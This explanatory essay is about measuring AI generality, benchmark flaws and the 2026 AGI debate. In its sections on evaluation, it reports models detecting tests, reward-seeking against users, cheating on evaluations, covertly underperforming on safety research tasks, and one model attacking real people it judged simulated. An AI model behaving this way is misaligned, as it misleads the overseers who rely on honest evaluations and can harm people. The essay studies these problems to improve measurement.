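A general factor adds to the record of what a model can do because it helps to predict results on tests the model hasn't taken, as the ECI does for time horizons. Dhar and colleagues say that a hidden property called intelligence adds nothing to that record, but a general factor can help with prediction as a statistical summary, without being a real property inside the model.

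A better reason to measure generality directly is that a general factor describes differences among a group of models, not the breadth of any one of them. If every model could do only arithmetic and spelling, but some were better at both, the group would have a strong general factor even though no model was generally intelligent. If every model answered every question on every test perfectly, the scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no general factor. Krakauer suggests that a claim about approaching AGI should be a claim about the correlations between benchmarks, but those correlations could change without any single system becoming able to make good decisions in more situations.

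## When does a high score fail to show general ability?

A high score fails to show general ability when something else, such as leaked answers, could have produced it, or when the test covers too little of what a general system should be able to do. Strong correlations between benchmarks don't rule out these problems, because developers can prepare a model for many benchmarks at once.

### What a test has to establish

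A test is valid for a claim if the score is good evidence for that claim, so the same test can be valid for one claim and not for another. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. Small programs hidden from the model then check whether the change works and whether it has broken anything else.

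A pass shows that a model can repair Python code only if the repair works and the model worked it out instead of remembering it. To show general intelligence, a tester also needs evidence from very different tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that results on *n* tasks give a guarantee about unseen tasks that is about √*n* times tighter than a result on one task gives, so a hundred tasks make it about ten times tighter. But this assumes that the unseen tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so success on a hundred Python repairs is poor evidence that a model can run a shop.

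### Leaked answers and faulty marking

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

One was that the benchmark often marked correct work as wrong. Software engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The most common fault was a check that required unnecessary details. In one problem, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The checks look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. Other checks tested features that weren't in the description.

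About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16 percent, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so most of that model's failures could have been due to faulty problems.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions or answers during training. The Python projects are public, and developers often train models on public code. Given only a problem's reference number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the official repair word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The checks for one of them required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

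The two faults make each other worse. A check that rejects a correct fix still accepts the original fix, so a model that has memorized the original has an advantage over one that solves the problem independently.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI also favors problems that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though these cost more. Publishers can password-protect a benchmark or add a "canary", a distinctive string that developers can use to filter it out of their training data.

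### Practice at one kind of test

A developer can also raise a score without leaked questions, by training a model on many similar tasks. The model gains a real skill, but its score becomes a worse guide to its other abilities. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment with office tasks, the gain on new tasks of the same kind was about two to six times the gain on outside benchmarks.

The remedy is to test the model, as they did, on tasks that the training didn't imitate, both before and after that training. Outsiders usually can't do this because companies rarely disclose what they trained on. Outsiders can at least check whether a model that does well on an established benchmark also does well on a new one with a different format.

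### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it. If one system gets 96 out of 100 easy problems right and another gets 98, the second may be slightly or vastly better. The score is then only a lower limit on what the system can do.

METR's original tasks mostly took human contractors 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, so they can't give a precise time horizon for a model that completes nearly all of them. Such a model might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would fix this, but paying people to spend days or weeks on each one is expensive. Newsroom America describes the tasks added in November as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones, so uncertainty about the human times may offset some of the precision gained from harder tasks.

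### Which people, under which conditions

Even accurate human times depend on who is timed. If METR timed a company's own engineers instead of testers who are new to the code, a 27-hour horizon could shrink to less than 3 hours. The longer figure is more useful for deciding whether to hire a contractor, and the shorter one for considering whether to replace experienced staff.

A more basic problem is that some studies compare AI systems with small or unusual groups of people. Turn Bench compared models with five people, and the 2011 study compared Q-learning with twenty people from one university department. The large, representative sample in Burnell and colleagues' plan would solve both problems.

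### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

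OpenAI found that as training progressed, o3 and newer models reasoned more often about how someone might grade or supervise them, in tests of ability and games as well as in tests of behavior.

When OpenAI's researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use, all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact gaps are uncertain. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), performance depended on whether the models correctly identified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they did, and 23 percent of the time when they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions.

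A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore score too low as well as too high. Its score may still be useful for comparisons, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use. The company responds by making tests more realistic and checking them against real use. It has to keep doing this because a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

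Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence even when the model seemed to think the situation was a simulation. They studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

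### Models that aim at the grader

A grader is the person or program that scores a model's work. A model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to do the task, so we can't tell them apart by a good score.

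In a study of versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users and developers. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The trend was stronger on some tests than others. These versions were not released to the public, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is in the products of late 2026.

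Some models break the rules of a test to get a better result. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried this at least some of the time. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, which suggests that cheating depends a lot on how developers train them. Asking the models afterwards is not a reliable check, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore reviews the records of its published tests by hand, with help from an automated monitor.

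Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
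| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

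### Why this matters more for decisions than for knowledge

A test of knowledge is harder to distort in these ways. The boiling point of water doesn't depend on whether someone is testing the model, and a model that only wants to please the grader still has to know the answer. (It might look the answer up or pretend not to know, so such tests aren't immune.)

The right decision, by contrast, depends on the situation and the goal. If the traveller from the first example believes the trip to the station is a drill and there is no train, staying at home for breakfast is sensible. An observer who didn't know this would conclude that the traveller was bad at catching trains. Similarly, if a model thinks nothing in a test is real, its choices there are weak evidence about its choices elsewhere.

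Reward-seeking is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition, which assumes the agent is trying to collect reward. By that standard, a model that satisfies the grader by any available means is making good decisions. This is consistent within their theory, where the reward defines the goal. In a real test, the reward only stands in for what the examiner wants, so the score measures how good the model is at getting marks.

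If a test is supposed to show that a model can debug a complicated program, finding a shortcut around the debugging is no evidence that it can. Finding a shortcut that the examiner overlooked is still an ability, and it takes some of the breadth that AlphaGo lacked, since AlphaGo could never have considered making a prank phone call to its opponent.

### When a low score hides an ability

Test conditions can also make a system look weaker than it is. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness did this by discarding a model's reasoning between moves. Limiting how much a model can reason before it acts can have the same effect. On Agentick's grid tasks, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored about ten times higher when it could reason briefly before each move.

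Sometimes the cause is a technical fault. In the original SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-bench Verified, some checks could fail because of the computer's operating system or its version of Python. One of UK AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a setup error, so failing it showed nothing about the model's ability.

A model may also score below its ability. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra met about 16 percent of the hidden requirements on a set of coding tasks presented as research into AI capabilities, but about 10 percent on matched tasks presented as safety research. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the model may have found the safety tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse openly. An evaluator who used only the safety version would have missed more than a third of what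 the model could do.

An evaluator should therefore try several harnesses, time limits and wordings before concluding that a system can't do something, and should report which ones they used. But adjusting the harness until the score rises can fit it to that test, so the final measurement should use tasks that weren't used to make the adjustments.

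## Do the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 count as AGI if the term only requires that one system can attempt almost any task someone puts into words, but not yet if it requires doing most paid work as well as people do. Several definitions fall between these two standards, and nobody can apply them with confidence because the necessary measurements don't exist.

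### The claims of September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores but didn't use the term AGI.

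The AGI Society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody can check Huang's claim. That is a bigger problem than his commercial interest, which doesn't make the claim false.

Both had been more specific earlier in the year, as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports. Huang said AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. This standard requires little breadth and leaves a lot to luck, because if enough agents release apps, one may have a hit without being good at much.

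Brockman's version was better. He expected AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, and considered OpenAI 70 to 80 percent of the way there. Epoch AI's trials on its own employees' work come close to testing this, and none of the six models in the latest round met the standard for an employee. By September, Brockman was acknowledging that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined hadn't come, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*

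### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests going back to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Diario TI reports that the comparison used tests of Astra itself, results from earlier systems, and estimates, and that the Society found no comparable test for some abilities. The direct evidence comes mostly from recent benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. The Society could cite only earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

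Some older tests need a body. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. A model that works inside software can't attempt this without a robot.

The Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. That conclusion is fair, but Astra could still be AGI, because it may have abilities that nobody has tested.

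The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced its proof about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. A driverless car, a chess engine and a theorem prover could pass three different tests between them without any of the three being general. A company could connect them to a program that decides which one to use, and the combination might then count as general. But much of the purpose of general intelligence is to decide which one to use and what to do when none of them fits, so someone would have to build the combination and test it as a whole.

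### Ten tasks and a thought experiment

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus referred instead to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks:

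- For ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- For experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- For the most capable people: write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and convert published proofs into a form a computer can check.

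If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide who wins. Using ten completely separate systems to do the tasks doesn't count.

The official count of completed tasks is still zero. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, in a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. The judges don't seem to have ruled on any task since. The real count may be higher, because hardly anyone has run the tests. The task of converting proofs into a form a computer can check looks closest to completion. In August, Anthropic described how Claude found a new result about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, and worked with a staff member on a computer-checkable version.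 Astra did the same for OpenAI's fluid-flow proof. But a later clarification of the bet requires a system to convert 20 out of 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics. The full scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, though its games are far simpler than most that people buy.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The scoring supports this, because only six of the ten tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts. A system that did all six would still need two from the hardest group to reach eight, and almost no human could do that. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. That seems right, but a system with fewer than eight could still be general.

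Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a harder test in The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. He suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. No current leading model can take this test, because their training data all includes material about relativity. A developer would have to train a new model on far less text than usual, and a single modern document in that text could give away the answer. Success would be very strong evidence of originality, but failure would show very little, since every other physicist of 1911 also failed or was slower than Einstein.

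### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AI reached AGI years before the announcements of 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language can also do many other things.

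In people, language is separate enough from reasoning that someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still be able to play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation. This is plausible, but it supports a claim about how general the models are, not how well they perform. If generality alone is enough for AGI, the 2026 models obviously qualify, and so did their much weaker predecessors.

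Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since its early days, objects that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, rather than the whole internet. His objection reflects Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, but sets the bar above human level. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

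Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that people who claim AGI has arrived mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. They also distinguish statistical approximation from general intelligence. Their point about benchmarks is strong, because many have turned out to be contaminated or too narrow. The point about approximation matters less here, because decision-making strength doesn't depend on what goes on inside a system.

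Forrester takes a position in between and calls Astra a "barely competent" AGI. Its analysts use three criteria: learning, collaboration and the ability to build tools. They acknowledge that Astra learns only within a single session and collaborates unreliably, so it falls well short on two of the three.

### What the mathematics shows

In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Results this deep are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only speeds up what people can already do, although the systems that produced them may differ from the one Goertzel tried.

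These results are weaker evidence of breadth. Ninety solutions from one list are good evidence of range within mathematics, but not outside it. *AI #196*, the issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter that celebrated the Riemann proof, describes AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

Nobody would doubt a great mathematician's general intelligence over some clumsy prose, but evaluators can't assume that a machine has other abilities, as they can with a person.

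Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. When Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, a computer could confirm that the shorter version was still valid, but most work can't be checked in an equivalent way.

### A trial across several fields

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, ran into this problem when he tried Claude Fable 5.2 in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He then gave the model several very different projects.

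Fable turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console on its first attempt, without public instructions. When Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming local building projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues and estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 percent. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before launch because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor service, so the trial doesn't show whether Fable could have run it.

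The model's research paper, on how the cost of registering a company affects the number of new companies, had a clever design and ran to 182 pages. The model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, but it did not publish its plans and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

Mollick's verdict is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Most of the failures he describes are failures of judgment. For example, a website about poetry was accurate but dull. The model could fix it in minutes once he complained, but it didn't notice the problem by itself. He admits that it is sometimes hard to tell such a weakness from his own failure to explain what he wanted. His projects are a small, informal sample, but they are useful because they cover work that benchmark designers usually do in advance,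 such as choosing the question and deciding when the answer is good enough.

Newer models aren't better at everything. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. In December, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but less useful in many ways. Such reversals would be surprising if a single ability governed everything these models do.

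### One definition at a time

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. The most anyone can do is take each definition separately.

| Definition | Do the leading models qualify? | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making strength | They are strong, but the definition has no pass mark | People and models on the same wide range of long, interactive tasks |
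| Efficient learning | Yes in small unfamiliar games; unproven for skills in general | How fast they learn practical skills over weeks, and how much related training they had |
| Human cognitive range | Probably not, because of long-term memory | A current profile compared with a representative sample of adults |
| Economic work | Not on the evidence so far | Results across most occupations, including deciding what work to do |

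Decision-making strength comes in degrees, so a definition of AGI has to set a threshold. Genewein and colleagues set it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The leading models would probably meet that threshold on short, well-defined tasks at a computer, and they beat experts at choosing AI experiments. There is too little evidence to say how they compare with an ordinary adult on long projects with vague goals. Ordinary adults also make many bad decisions, so a model could easily be above the median on such projects and still seem weak to a professor who compares it with good students.

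The verdict on cognitive range is the most likely to be out of date, because the last official score was GPT-5's 57 percent. A system that doesn't retain what it learns after a session ends would still score zero on long-term memory storage, but a developer who solved that one problem could change the verdict quickly.

The economic verdict is the firmest, because people have directly compared the models' work with work that clients or employers accept. OpenAI's charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, which is improving rapidly. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on a test of operating a computer, Astra succeeded more often than its predecessor and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. On a test of automating whole business processes, however, Astra still failed more than half the time.
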